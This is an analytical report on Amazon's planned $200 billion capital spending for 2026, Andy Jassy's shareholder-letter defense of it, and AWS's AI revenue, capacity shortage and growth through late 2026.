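# Andy Jassy's Defense of Amazon's $200 Billion Capital Spending Plan for 2026

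## Amazon's cloud business and the $200 billion plan

Amazon, based in Seattle, sells goods online, runs a marketplace for other sellers and rents out computing power. On February 5, 2026, it announced that it would spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, over 50% more than in 2025, most of it on data centers, servers and chips to run artificial intelligence. Its shares fell sharply. On April 9, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the plan in his annual letter to shareholders. The strength of his defense depends mostly on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business.

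AWS sells processing power, storage and databases over the internet, so customers can use Amazon's machines instead of buying their own. Its customers include start-ups, large enterprises, government agencies and universities, according to Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Most AWS revenue comes from charging customers for the amount they use. Customers can also buy a fixed quantity of some services for a set term, and Amazon then records the revenue evenly over that term. Jassy headed AWS from 2006 until he took over the whole of Amazon in July 2021.

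Amazon reports its results in three segments. Two of them, North America and International, consist mainly of the stores, along with advertising and subscriptions such as Prime. AWS is the third. The figures for 2025, in billions of dollars, look like this:

| Segment | Net sales | Operating income | Operating margin | Net additions to property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 426.3 | 29.6 | 6.9% | 35.9 |
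| International | 161.9 | 4.8 | 2.9% | 7.6 |
| AWS | 128.7 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 96.5 |
| Corporate | – | – | – | 2.3 |
| Total | 716.9 | 80.0 | 11.2% | 142.4 |

In 2025, AWS brought in 18% of Amazon's sales and 57% of its operating income, which is profit before interest and tax. Its operating income was about 35 cents per dollar of sales, compared with 7 cents for the North American stores. (The figure of "over 60%" in Reuters' *Amazon sees 50% boost to capital spending this year, shares tumble* (2026) is a little high for 2025.) AWS also accounted for two thirds of the new property and equipment. Amazon divides the cost of its servers among segments according to who uses them, so a machine that runs the online store's AI shopping assistant counts toward the stores.

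### Five financial terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. News reports put Amazon's capex for 2025 at either $128 billion or $131 billion, and both figures come from its fourth-quarter results. Amazon (2026) reported gross purchases of property and equipment of $131.8 billion for the year, which some reports cut to $131 billion. Subtracting the $3.5 billion it received from equipment sales and supplier incentives leaves $128.3 billion net. The $142.4 billion in the table is a broader measure that also includes equipment Amazon had received but not yet paid for, and some that it leases.

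The planned $200 billion is 56% above Amazon's net capital spending for 2025 and 52% above its gross spending. Amazon's announcement did not specify whether the 2026 figure is gross or net. It is probably net, because the annual report uses "cash capital expenditures" for the net amount. The difference is small given that Amazon described the figure as "about" $200 billion.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. AWS had sales of $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and Jassy often cites four times that amount, $142 billion. This is higher than AWS's actual 2025 sales of $128.7 billion because the business grew during the year. A run rate gives a fair picture of a fast-growing business's current size, but it matches a full year's sales only if revenue stays at the latest quarter's level.

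Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its net purchases of property and equipment. Amazon reports it as a total for the preceding twelve months. For 2025 it was $139.5 billion minus $128.3 billion, or $11.2 billion, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. Amazon reported a further drop, to $1.2 billion, for the twelve months to March 2026. Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* wrongly gives the $11.2 billion as the result of the fourth quarter alone, which produced about $16 billion.

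Depreciation is the yearly charge against profit that spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. Amazon spreads the cost equally over five to six years for servers and networking equipment, ten to thirteen for heavy equipment and up to forty for buildings. Buying $50 billion of servers with a five-year life would therefore use $50 billion of cash more or less at once, but lower profit by only $10 billion a year for five years. This delay is why a company can report record profits during a spending surge. Amazon's depreciation on property and equipment was $41.9 billion in 2025. AWS's share was $21.5 billion, up 61% in a year when AWS's sales grew by 20%.

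Return on invested capital (ROIC) is a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested in the business. If $200 billion of new assets added $20 billion a year to after-tax operating profit, the return on those assets would be 10%. In his February 5 statement, Jassy predicted "strong long-term return on invested capital" but gave no number or date.

### The announcement

Amazon announced the plan in its earnings release for the last quarter of 2025. The results were mostly good. Sales rose 14% to $213.4 billion, and AWS grew 24%, its fastest pace in 13 quarters. Jassy said the company expected "to invest about $200 billion in capital expenditures across Amazon in 2026".

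Jassy named AI, chips, robotics and low earth orbit satellites as the opportunities behind the $200 billion plan. On the call with analysts that afternoon, he said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, and Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) reports that he said most of the AWS part was for AI workloads. Some of the money is also for the rest of AWS's business. In CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*, Jassy says ordinary cloud computing, where companies move existing systems out of their own server rooms, is growing faster than Amazon had anticipated.

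Amazon gave no breakdown in dollars. The best guide is AWS's share of Amazon's net additions to property and equipment, which was 51% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. At the 2025 share, AWS would get about $136 billion of the $200 billion. The word "predominantly" and the rising share both suggest a higher figure, but that would still leave a good deal of money for warehouses, delivery buildings and robots. Amazon said in its annual report that it expects spending on the fulfillment network to rise in 2026 too.

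Amazon Leo, a planned satellite broadband service, is a smaller item in the plan. It had 180 satellites in orbit by February, with more than 20 launches scheduled for 2026. Through February, Amazon had recorded most of Leo's costs as immediate expenses rather than capex. It will begin to count some of them as capex once the service is commercially viable, and it expected a commercial launch in 2026. Part of the increase in capex may therefore be money that Amazon was already spending but recording as expenses.

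How far did the plan exceed expectations? Reports disagree. CRN wrote that Wall Street had expected $160 billion, which would make the excess $40 billion, or 25%. The other reports sit close together and lower:

- Neowin's *Amazon shares slide 11% after hours on massive $200B capex plan* gives $146 billion.
- Tiger Brokers' *Amazon's AI Investment Surpasses Google with $200 Billion Spending Forecast* gives $146.1 billion.
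- Newser's *Amazon Dives 11% After Announcing $200B AI Spend*, which summarizes an Associated Press story, gives about $147 billion and names the data firm FactSet as the source.
- Bloomberg gives about $150 billion.

Averages of analysts' forecasts normally differ somewhat, depending on which analysts the compiler includes and when they last updated their forecasts. CRN's figure is the outlier, and CRN gives no source for it. It is safer to say that Amazon's plan exceeded the forecasts by $50 billion to $54 billion, or more than a third.

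The surprise looks even larger when measured as a change from the year before. Net capex was $128 billion in 2025, so the analysts' forecast of $146 billion implied an increase of about $18 billion. Amazon announced an increase of about $72 billion, four times as much. But the forecasts were arguably too low on the evidence available at the time. Net capex in the last quarter of 2025 was $38.5 billion, a yearly pace of $154 billion, so analysts were in effect predicting that Amazon's spending would slow down.

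### The fall in the shares

Amazon's shares closed 4.4% lower on February 5, before the company announced its plan. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had published its own spending plan the previous evening, and Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) describes investors' doubts that such sums would ever raise profits. In after-hours trading, Amazon's shares fell about another 11%, to about $199.

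The shares recovered about half of that second loss by the end of the next day. The market report *Stock Market Update* lists a close on February 6 of $210.32, down $12.37, or 5.55%. That was still the biggest one-day fall in six months, and with 10.7 billion shares outstanding, it cut Amazon's market value by about $133 billion. Over the two days, the shares lost almost 10%. The "11%" in many headlines refers to the after-hours low, and no regular session closed with a loss that large.

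Capital spending was the main reason for the drop, but not the only one. Amazon forecast operating income of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and even the top of that range was below the $22.04 billion analysts had expected. GeekWire's *Amazon stock sinks 10% after Q4 profit miss* also cites fourth-quarter profit below expectations, but any miss was slight. Constellation Research reported that earnings of $1.95 a share matched Wall Street's forecast.

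Investors seem to have believed Amazon would spend the $200 billion, because on February 6 they bid up the companies that would receive it. Reuters' *Dow hits 50,000, Nvidia soars as traders focus on AI spending* (2026) reports that Nvidia and other chipmakers soared that day, while Amazon tumbled.

### Jassy's first defense

Reuters called Jassy's tone on the call defensive. Asked about the spending, he told the analysts, "This isn't some sort of quixotic top-line grab." He was denying that Amazon would spend to increase revenue, the "top line", for its own sake and at a poor return. His main argument was that AWS had earned strong returns on its core cloud business and would do the same with AI. He added that AWS had long experience of forecasting demand without leaving much capacity idle, and was quickly turning new capacity into revenue.

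Some of the numbers supported Jassy's case. AWS's backlog, the value of signed contracts for service not yet delivered, was $244 billion, up 40% in a year. But AWS's operating margin was 35%, down from 36.9% a year earlier. CRN reports that the margin rose 0.4 percentage points on the year, but Amazon's tables show that this gain was on the previous quarter. AWS was growing faster but keeping slightly less of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, in a year when its depreciation had jumped.

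Jassy also compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end, enormous demand for computing came from AI laboratories and what he called a couple of runaway applications. At the other, ordinary companies used AI to save money on things like customer service and fraud detection. He said the middle, where companies would run AI inside their main products and operations, might be the largest and most durable part, but "the lion's share of that demand is still yet to come". This is in some tension with his other explanation, that Amazon was spending because demand was already very high. Both can be true, but together they mean that the case for the plan rested from the start on a forecast as well as on orders in hand.

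He was more defensive about competitors. On the earnings call (Amazon, 2026), he reminded analysts that 24% growth on $142 billion is very different from faster growth on a much smaller base, and said that AWS was adding more revenue than its rivals. The claim holds against Google, though not by a wide margin. Google Cloud's revenue grew 48% to $17.75 billion in the same quarter, about $5.8 billion more than a year before, while AWS added $6.8 billion. Reuters gives only a growth rate for Microsoft's cloud, Azure, of 39%, which is not enough to show whether AWS added more revenue.

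### What the rivals planned

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are the hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale. Reuters put their expected combined spending for 2026 at more than $630 billion. Amazon's plan was the largest of the four, followed by Alphabet's at $175 billion to $185 billion. Tiger Brokers gives a maximum of $135 billion for Meta, while Neowin gives $125 billion.

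Microsoft's figure is the least certain. Tiger Brokers puts it below $100 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters total. Even with Alphabet and Meta at the top of their ranges, the other three companies add up to $520 billion, which leaves at least $110 billion for Microsoft. The different periods probably explain some of the gap, since half of Microsoft's fiscal year fell in 2025, when all the companies were spending less.

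Amazon's lead also shrinks when warehouse spending is excluded. If AWS received only the same share of spending as in 2025, its $136 billion would be well below Alphabet's total and about level with Meta's maximum. Those companies' totals also cover more than AI, so the announced figures don't support an exact ranking or the claim that Amazon outspends Google on AI.

Investors reacted differently to the four plans. According to Reuters, analysts largely welcomed Alphabet's plan, because its cloud revenue was growing so fast, and Meta's too, while Microsoft's shares had fallen the week before when its cloud growth barely beat estimates. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, similarly objected that Amazon was spending too much for the growth it was producing. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought that Amazon had little choice and must "invest at these levels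 just to stay in the race". This defense of the plan differs from Jassy's. Amazon could need to spend $200 billion to keep its place and still earn a poor return on the money, particularly if its three largest rivals have reached the same conclusion about their own spending.

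## What Jassy's April 2026 letter argues

Amazon's chief executive has written to shareholders every year since founder Jeff Bezos wrote the first letter for 1997. Jassy's fifth letter was dated April 9, 2026. GeekWire identified its thesis as the sentence "We're not investing approximately $200 billion in capex in 2026 on a hunch" and saw in it an unstated plea for patience.

The letter's theme is that progress rarely follows a straight line, an idea Jassy takes from an album title by The Beths, a New Zealand band. He draws five lessons from it, with examples from grocery delivery, warehouse robots, satellites and the Alexa assistant. He defends AI spending in only part of the letter, under the lesson "When you identify disproportionate inflections, bet big". He uses "inflection" to mean a turning point in technology or in how customers behave.

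He first argues that a company that believes it has found one of these shifts should "invest as aggressively as you responsibly can", even though the jump in spending will attract scrutiny. He concedes that telling a huge shift from a merely interesting one takes judgment and that "Reasonable people can disagree." He then says AI is a huge one and addresses three questions from the public debate: whether AI is over-hyped, whether it is a bubble, and whether its margins and return on invested capital will be appealing. His answers, "at least for Amazon", are "no, no, and yes".

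The qualifier limits Jassy's claim to Amazon's own returns, whereas a bubble is a condition of a whole market. His statement could hold even if other AI investors lost a great deal of money, as long as Amazon did well. Thurrott's *Amazon CEO Tries to Explain $200 Billion in AI Spending to Shareholders* omits the qualifier and presents him as flatly denying that there is a bubble.

### The six claims

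Jassy supports his answers with six numbered claims, which he calls "truths that are hard to debate". In his order, they are:

1. People have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT, a chatbot made by OpenAI, reached 100 million users in two months, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each reportedly have a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion.
2. Companies are choosing AWS for AI. Its AI revenue run rate passed $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which Jassy puts down to its range of services, its security and the data that customers already keep there.
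3. AWS could be growing even faster. It added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, but it still cannot serve all the demand.
4. Amazon's chips are a big business and improve AWS's economics. Jassy expects Trainium, Amazon's alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" at scale, and to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference, the running of trained models to answer requests.
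5. The faster AWS grows, the more cash it uses at first. It pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, and then collects revenue for years.
6. Customer commitments, or promises to buy a stated amount of service, make the spending predictable. OpenAI has committed to over $100 billion, and Jassy writes that Amazon has commitments for "a substantial portion" of the capex it plans for AWS in 2026.

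Amazon also published this passage as a separate excerpt, with an introduction that calls its claims "key truths". The excerpt starts just after Jassy's remark that reasonable people can disagree, so it omits that concession.

Jassy concludes that Amazon is willing to "endure short-term FCF headwinds", meaning lower free cash flow, in return for a large surplus later. He calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, lists AWS's advantages, and writes, "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this". He says Amazon is investing to be "the meaningful leader", and that its business, operating income and free cash flow "will be much larger because of it".

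The promise of "larger" is weak because if spending $200 billion added $6 billion a year to Amazon's after-tax operating profit, that profit would be larger, but the return would be only 3%. The case for the plan therefore depends on Jassy's "yes" to the question about returns, which he does not repeat in his closing sentence.

### The argument as a set of premises

Jassy's claims are separate points, and he does not spell out how they combine. A fair reconstruction looks like this:

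1. A company that finds a disproportionate shift should invest as aggressively as it responsibly can.
2. AI is such a shift, and demand for AI computing will keep growing for years.
3. Customers will buy enough of that computing from AWS to fill the capacity Amazon is building.
4. AWS has to pay for capacity up to two years before it can bill for it, so serving customers in 2027 and 2028 means spending in 2026.
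5. Amazon can afford to wait for the revenue.
6. Over its useful life, the new capacity will earn an attractive return on what it cost.

Therefore, Amazon should spend about $200 billion in 2026.

The conclusion depends on all six. For example, demand for AI could boom while customers went to Google or Microsoft, or AWS could fill every server it installs at prices too low to repay the cost. Jassy says least about whether Amazon can afford to wait. He writes that the company is willing to accept weak cash flow, which is different from being able to, and he does not mention borrowing.

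This reconstruction of Jassy's argument leaves out some of his claims because they support the argument but are not essential to it. The speed of adoption is evidence that demand will keep growing. Customer commitments are evidence that AWS will fill its capacity, and probably the best evidence in the letter, but AWS could fill it without them. Most customers pay for what they use, so AWS has always had to build capacity before customers committed to using it.

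Jassy gives the advantage he expects AWS to get from using its own Trainium chips, but no margin for AI services on either Trainium or Nvidia's chips. Shareholders therefore cannot tell whether AWS can earn a good return on AI with Nvidia's chips, which would make Trainium a bonus, or whether the whole plan depends on Trainium.

The premises also do not support $200 billion in particular, since they would support $150 billion or $250 billion about as well. The rule limits spending with the word "responsibly", which Jassy does not define. Unserved demand and customer commitments could in principle determine the amount, but he gives no total for either.

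Both also concern only AWS, and none of the six claims supports the part of the $200 billion meant for warehouses, robots and satellites. Jassy argues for that spending elsewhere in the letter, saying he is "confident" it will bring meaningful growth and returns, but he again gives no figure.

### Facts, forecasts and analogies

Some of the letter's "truths" are facts about the past, such as AWS's growth in late 2025. Near the end, Jassy also reports that free cash flow fell that year. The $15 billion AI run rate also describes the past, but only Amazon can check it. GeekWire notes that Amazon had not reported such a figure before.

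Other claims are forecasts: the doubling of power capacity, the savings from Trainium, the revenue in 2027 and 2028, and the growth that Jassy expects to be "even bigger" than today's. One important forecast is easy to mistake for a fact because it is in the present tense. Jassy writes that the cash flow and returns on AWS's investments "are cumulatively quite attractive a couple years after being in service". This may well describe AWS's older data centers, but for AI it is a prediction, because Amazon bought much of its AI equipment in 2025 or later and had not been running it for a couple of years by April 2026.

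Amazon's chips have a revenue run rate of over $20 billion, all of it from customers who rent computing that uses them. Jassy says the figure would be about $50 billion if the chips business were a separate company selling this year's output to AWS and others. The $50 billion is an estimate of what Amazon might charge for the chips, largely to itself.

Jassy relies on two analogies to make much of his case. The first compares AI to electricity. He writes that when Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, people saw a better way to light a room but didn't foresee that electricity would change every factory and home. That change took 40 years, he writes, and AI "appears to be moving ten times faster". Taken literally, this means four years, which would have ended in November 2026 if counted from ChatGPT's launch, though he presumably meant it more loosely. The comparison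 illustrates how much a technology can matter, but doesn't address how much money the owners of the power stations made.

The other analogy, with AWS's first build-out, is much more relevant because the same company made the same kind of investment. Capital spending rose then too, and free cash flow suffered. Jassy recalls that Amazon's 2014 review of AWS's operating plan began with a senior leader asking, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS had revenue of $4.6 billion that year, according to the previous year's letter, and its revenue in 2025 was 28 times as large.

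Still, this is one example, chosen because it succeeded. Jassy admits in the same letter that some of Amazon's grocery experiments failed and that AWS's first database service did not catch on. In his most striking comparison, AWS's AI revenue run rate three years into the AI boom is nearly 260 times the $58 million that AWS had reached three years after its commercial launch. But he does not give AWS's capital spending at the earlier date. If spending is now more than 260 times as high, AWS is getting less AI revenue per dollar spent than it got from cloud computing at the same stage.

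### What Jassy leaves out

The letter sets no target for return on invested capital. Jassy calls the expected return "appealing" and "quite attractive", terms a shareholder could accept whether they think 8% is poor or fine. Because he gives no number or date for that return, no later result could show that he was wrong.

He does not give the share of spending that commitments cover either. "Substantial" could reasonably mean anything from 30% to 80%. If AWS gets $136 billion of the plan, as it would at its 2025 share, that range runs from about $41 billion to $109 billion, or from a fifth of the $200 billion to just over half. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) applies the phrase to the whole $200 billion, although Jassy limited it to AWS's capex. He also mentions other agreements that are "completed (and unannounced), or deep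 in process", which groups signed contracts with unfinished negotiations. He does not define how firm a commitment has to be, and Thurrott objects that it is only a promise.

AI revenue has no definition. Renting out a server with AI chips surely counts, but the storage and databases that an AI company uses with it may not. Jassy says that customers who expand their use of AI also buy many "non-AI services", so Amazon must decide which services to count. Corey Quinn, chief cloud economist at The Duckbill Group, had made the same complaint a year earlier in notes on Jassy's previous letter, which appear in Jassy and Quinn's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2025). Quinn had seen an Amazon job advertisement that called S3, AWS's basic storage service, an "AI service", and he asked the company to "Be specific, please."

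Jassy accepts that Amazon may invest "a little more than needed" and promises to "pull back when something isn't working", but he gives no condition for cutting the plan, such as a level of idle capacity, cash flow or customer default. Amazon may well have such limits internally and prefer not to tell its rivals, but shareholders cannot check the promise without knowing them.

Jassy also wrote little or nothing about the independent merchants who account for most of the products sold on Amazon, as Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026) points out. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an analyst who follows the marketplace, called the omission "striking". It suggests how much the argument for AI spending crowded the rest of the business out of the letter, though it does not weaken that argument.

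### The April 2025 letter

Jassy had defended a smaller plan a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that he told analysts in February 2025 to expect capital spending of around $100 billion or more that year. Silicon UK's *Amazon Chief Jassy Defends AI Spending* treats his April 2025 letter as a defense of that plan, although the letter does not mention the $100 billion. In the letter, Jassy discusses the spending in a short answer to his own question, "OK, I buy AI is big; but why invest this much this quickly?"

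The core of the argument was already there. AI was a once-in-a-lifetime change, AWS had to pay for capacity long before it could charge for it, and past returns at AWS showed that the wait was worthwhile. The details changed more:

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex plan for the year | About $100 billion, not in the letter | About $200 billion |
| AWS's AI revenue run rate | "Multi-billion-dollar" | Over $15 billion |
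| Customer commitments | None mentioned | "A substantial portion" of AWS's capex |
| Wait before billing customers | "Many months" | 6 to 24 months |
| Life of a data center | At least 15 to 20 years | Over 30 years |
| Trainium2's advantage in performance for the price | 30% to 40% | About 30% |

The commitments are the most important addition because they let Jassy point to customers who had promised to buy, whereas in 2025 he had asked shareholders to trust his reading of demand. Jassy does not explain why the expected life of a data center rose by at least ten years between the two letters, a change that makes the investment look better, though the newer figure is consistent with Amazon's accounts, which spread the cost of buildings over up to 40 years. The slightly lower figure for Trainium2, the second version of the chip, may only reflect a different comparison. In 2025 Jassy compared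 it with the Nvidia-style computing that AWS customers could then rent, and in 2026 with "comparable GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia sells.

Amazon's net capex for 2025 came to $128 billion, more than it had planned. In July 2026, Jassy raised the 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud* that in late October Jassy still expected to spend that much.

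## AI revenue and the shortage of capacity

Jassy's first argument for spending $200 billion, and later $220 billion, is that customers want more AI computing than AWS can supply. His main figure for this in the April letter is an AI revenue run rate of over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AWS's results since then support his claim of a shortage, but it is much harder to judge whether the shortage will last.

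### What the $15 billion covers

If Amazon multiplied AWS's AI revenue for the quarter by four, that revenue was about $3.75 billion. If it multiplied March's revenue by twelve, the quarter's total was probably lower, since AI revenue was rising fast. Jassy does not say which method Amazon used.

AWS had not yet earned $15 billion from AI in a year. On the April call with analysts, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said AI revenue was growing by triple-digit percentages (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), which means it had at least doubled in a year. If it doubled steadily, AI revenue for the twelve months to March would be about $12 billion, and less if it grew faster.

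AI revenue was about a tenth of AWS revenue, measured against either the $142 billion run rate in Jassy's letter or the $150 billion that AWS reached in the same quarter as the AI figure. The $200 billion capital plan equals 13 years of AI revenue at the early 2026 rate. That comparison is a bit unfair to Jassy, because the plan also includes warehouses and satellites. The AI revenue of early 2026 also came from equipment AWS already had, and he expects much of the revenue from AWS's part of the plan to arrive in 2027 and 2028.

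It is fairer to compare AWS's AI revenue run rate with the $96.5 billion it added to property and equipment in 2025. The run rate was 16% of that amount before deducting running costs, though some of the equipment also serves ordinary cloud customers. The plan still depends mostly on AI revenue that AWS did not have when Jassy defended it.

Without a definition of AI revenue, the figure could be too high or too low. Jassy's remarks in July suggest that he defines it fairly narrowly. In Statement Dog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he separates AI from what he calls "core" services, which include ordinary processors, storage and databases even when AI companies use them. Later stages of training and the tools that AI agents use run mostly on ordinary processors. If Amazon applies this definition consistently, its AI figure leaves out much of the spending that exists only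 because of AI.

Other choices could raise the figure. AWS sells access to models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and others through Bedrock, its inference service. Jassy does not say whether AWS counts the full price of such a sale or only the part it keeps after paying the model's maker. The AI figure presumably also overlaps with the chips business's run rate of over $20 billion, since renting out a Trainium server would count toward both, so adding the two would count some revenue twice.

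### "Nearly 260 times larger"

The arithmetic behind this claim is right. AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch, and $15 billion is 259 times that. The comparison shows that AWS can sell a new type of computing far faster than it could sell its first services.

That is not very surprising, because AWS had to build its first business from nothing, whereas by the time ChatGPT came out it had data centers, a sales force and tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Many AI customers only had to add a service to an existing account. Part of the higher revenue also reflects more expensive equipment, since AI labs now order computing by the gigawatt, on specialized chips that cost far more than an ordinary server.

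Jassy doesn't give AWS's early capital spending, but dividing the $96.5 billion of 2025 additions by 259 gives a break-even amount of about $370 million. If AWS was adding less than that per year at the three-year mark, AI is so far bringing in less revenue per dollar of new equipment than AWS did then. If only half of the 2025 additions were for AI, the break-even amount falls to about $190 million.

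The 260-fold difference is better evidence of how big the AI boom is than of how well AWS is doing in it. OpenAI and Anthropic each reportedly have a run rate nearly twice AWS's AI revenue, and they reached it without an existing cloud business to build on.

### Power capacity

Cloud companies often measure their capacity by how much electricity their data centers can draw, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to double its capacity by the end of 2027. Jassy writes that AWS earns revenue from new capacity as fast as it installs it.

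Jassy had announced the plan to double capacity earlier. The Stack reports that in October 2025 he said AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027. That would quadruple capacity in five years, although The Stack describes it as a tripling in its heading. Annual growth would have to rise from 26% during the first doubling, which took about three years, to 41% during the second, which is supposed to take two.

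Amazon does not disclose AWS's total capacity, but these statements imply a minimum. AWS added 3.8 gigawatts in the twelve months to October 2025. Capacity added after 2022 made up half of the total, so the total was at least 7.6 gigawatts. It was probably well above that, because AWS also added capacity in the other years after 2022. To double the total in two years, AWS must add capacity faster, on average, than it did in those twelve months.

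On a call in July 2026, Jassy said AWS was on track to meet its target. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, pointed out that AWS's backlog was 2.5 times what it had been when Jassy set the target, and asked what this meant for capacity. Jassy replied that Amazon's spending projections already took the backlog into account, and he did not raise the target. One explanation is that AWS cannot build much faster, however many orders it has. This would fit his claim of a shortage, but it would also mean that a bigger budget does not buy proportionally more capacity.

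Jassy says two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and AWS refused because other customers needed it. These were requests rather than orders, and he doesn't name the customers or give a price. Buyers in a shortage also have good reason to ask for more than they need and to ask several suppliers at once, so the requests may overstate demand. Stronger evidence came in late April, when Jassy said Meta had committed to using tens of millions of Graviton cores, the separate processing units within the chips.

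### A shortage at today's prices

The size of a shortage depends on price. If AWS doubled its prices, some customers would leave and the shortage would shrink or disappear, so "unserved demand" means little without knowing what those customers would pay. Jassy gives neither the amount of this demand nor the price. The case for building a data center with a 30-year life depends on whether customers will still want to fill it, at prices that cover its cost, long after the current shortage ends.

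The shortage lasted through 2026. In July, Jassy said that even $220 billion of spending would leave AWS short of capacity that year, and that he expected the same in 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity coming in 2027 and quite a bit of 2028's. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that by October, Jassy said Amazon could see its largest deals into 2029. These reservations are better evidence of demand than a queue, though how much better depends on the terms of the contracts.

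He also said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". That rate equals about 2.25 million chips a year. Amazon (2026) said in its first-quarter report that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months. The October pace was therefore not much faster in number of chips, although newer chips each do more work and the first-quarter figure counts chips delivered rather than installed.

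Some of the demand comes from shortages. Jassy said in April that memory chip makers were giving priority to their largest customers, and that this was pushing companies that run their own servers into the cloud. This reason to move will weaken when memory is plentiful again, but companies that have already moved will probably stay because moving back is expensive. The shortage may therefore be bringing AWS sales forward rather than creating demand that won't last.

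AWS's competitors are short of capacity too. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that customers still wanted more than the company could supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese market report. This makes it unlikely that Jassy is mistaking a shortage specific to AWS for a broad rise in demand. It also means that several companies are building for the same unserved customers. If some of those customers are waiting for capacity from more than one supplier, the shortage could end sooner than any one supplier expects.

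### AI labs and ordinary companies

In July, Jassy again described demand as a barbell, with AI labs at one end and cost-cutting companies at the other. This description is more cautious than his letter. He said the labs were consuming "gobs and gobs of compute", and this time he named Claude Code and ChatGPT as runaway successes. Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so the lab end of the barbell consists largely of two companies.

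Jassy still expected the middle of the AI market to become the largest part, but most companies had not yet built AI into the software that runs their businesses. He admitted he did not know whether their demand would grow as steeply as demand from the AI labs had.

Under agreements with Amazon, OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, ramping up from 2027, and Anthropic will get up to five. Together that is up to seven gigawatts, which would take AWS nearly two years to add at its 2025 pace. If either company ran short of money, AWS would need other customers for a great deal of specialized equipment.

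There are also signs of growth among ordinary companies. In April, Jassy said that more than 125,000 customers used Bedrock heavily, including almost 80% of the Fortune 100. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. Without a starting amount, it is unclear whether this is a large sum. Jassy calls Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service, but that includes all its customers.

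Jassy also said in October that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. This is mildly encouraging, because companies pay for inference when they use AI, while a lab may pay for training long before it has a product to sell. But the figure doesn't show who the customers are, since labs also buy inference when they use AWS's machines to answer their own users' questions.

The safest part of the demand for Amazon's capacity may have little to do with AI. Jassy estimates that 85% of global IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises, and he expects most of it to move to the cloud over the next 10 to 20 years. That move would sustain demand for new data centers even if AI disappointed, but not for the AI chips inside them.

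### AWS's growth in 2026

AWS's growth rate rose in every quarter after Amazon announced the plan:

| Quarter | AWS sales ($ billions) | Growth on the year | Added since the previous quarter ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 24% | 2.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | 2.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 42.2 | 37% | 4.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 39.3% | 3.8 |

The acceleration in AWS's growth is the best evidence that a shortage of capacity had been holding it back. If AWS had lacked customers, new data centers would have stood partly empty and growth would not have sped up so much. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked in July whether new capacity explained the acceleration. Jassy agreed that AWS was adding a lot of capacity, but also credited its range of services, its security and companies moving out of their own server rooms.

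The AI run rate rose to over $25 billion in the second quarter, about 15% of AWS. Quarterly AI revenue rose from about $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion. The $2.5 billion increase was a little over half of AWS's revenue growth that quarter, although this estimate is rough because Amazon gave both run rates only as "over" a round number. The rest of AWS grew by about 6% in three months, an annual pace of about 27%.

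Amazon attributes part of that growth to AI too. Olsavsky said that when customers spend more on AI, their spending on core services also rises. This doesn't show that AI spending causes the rise, because a customer whose business is growing will probably buy more of both. Still, Amazon's explanation is plausible for AI agents, which do much of their work on ordinary processors.

The last column of the table is slightly less favorable than the growth rates, because AWS added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, and its quarterly growth slowed from 12% to 9%. Even so, 9% a quarter compounds to about 41% a year.

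### The October forecast

Jassy forecasts growth at about that rate. In Amazon's October results, he projected that AWS would grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. In the same statement, he said Amazon "may" have two businesses with $1 trillion in yearly revenue within 5 to 10 years. D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy was more definite on the call with analysts that AWS would be one of them. He had also talked of $1 trillion in July, but without a date.

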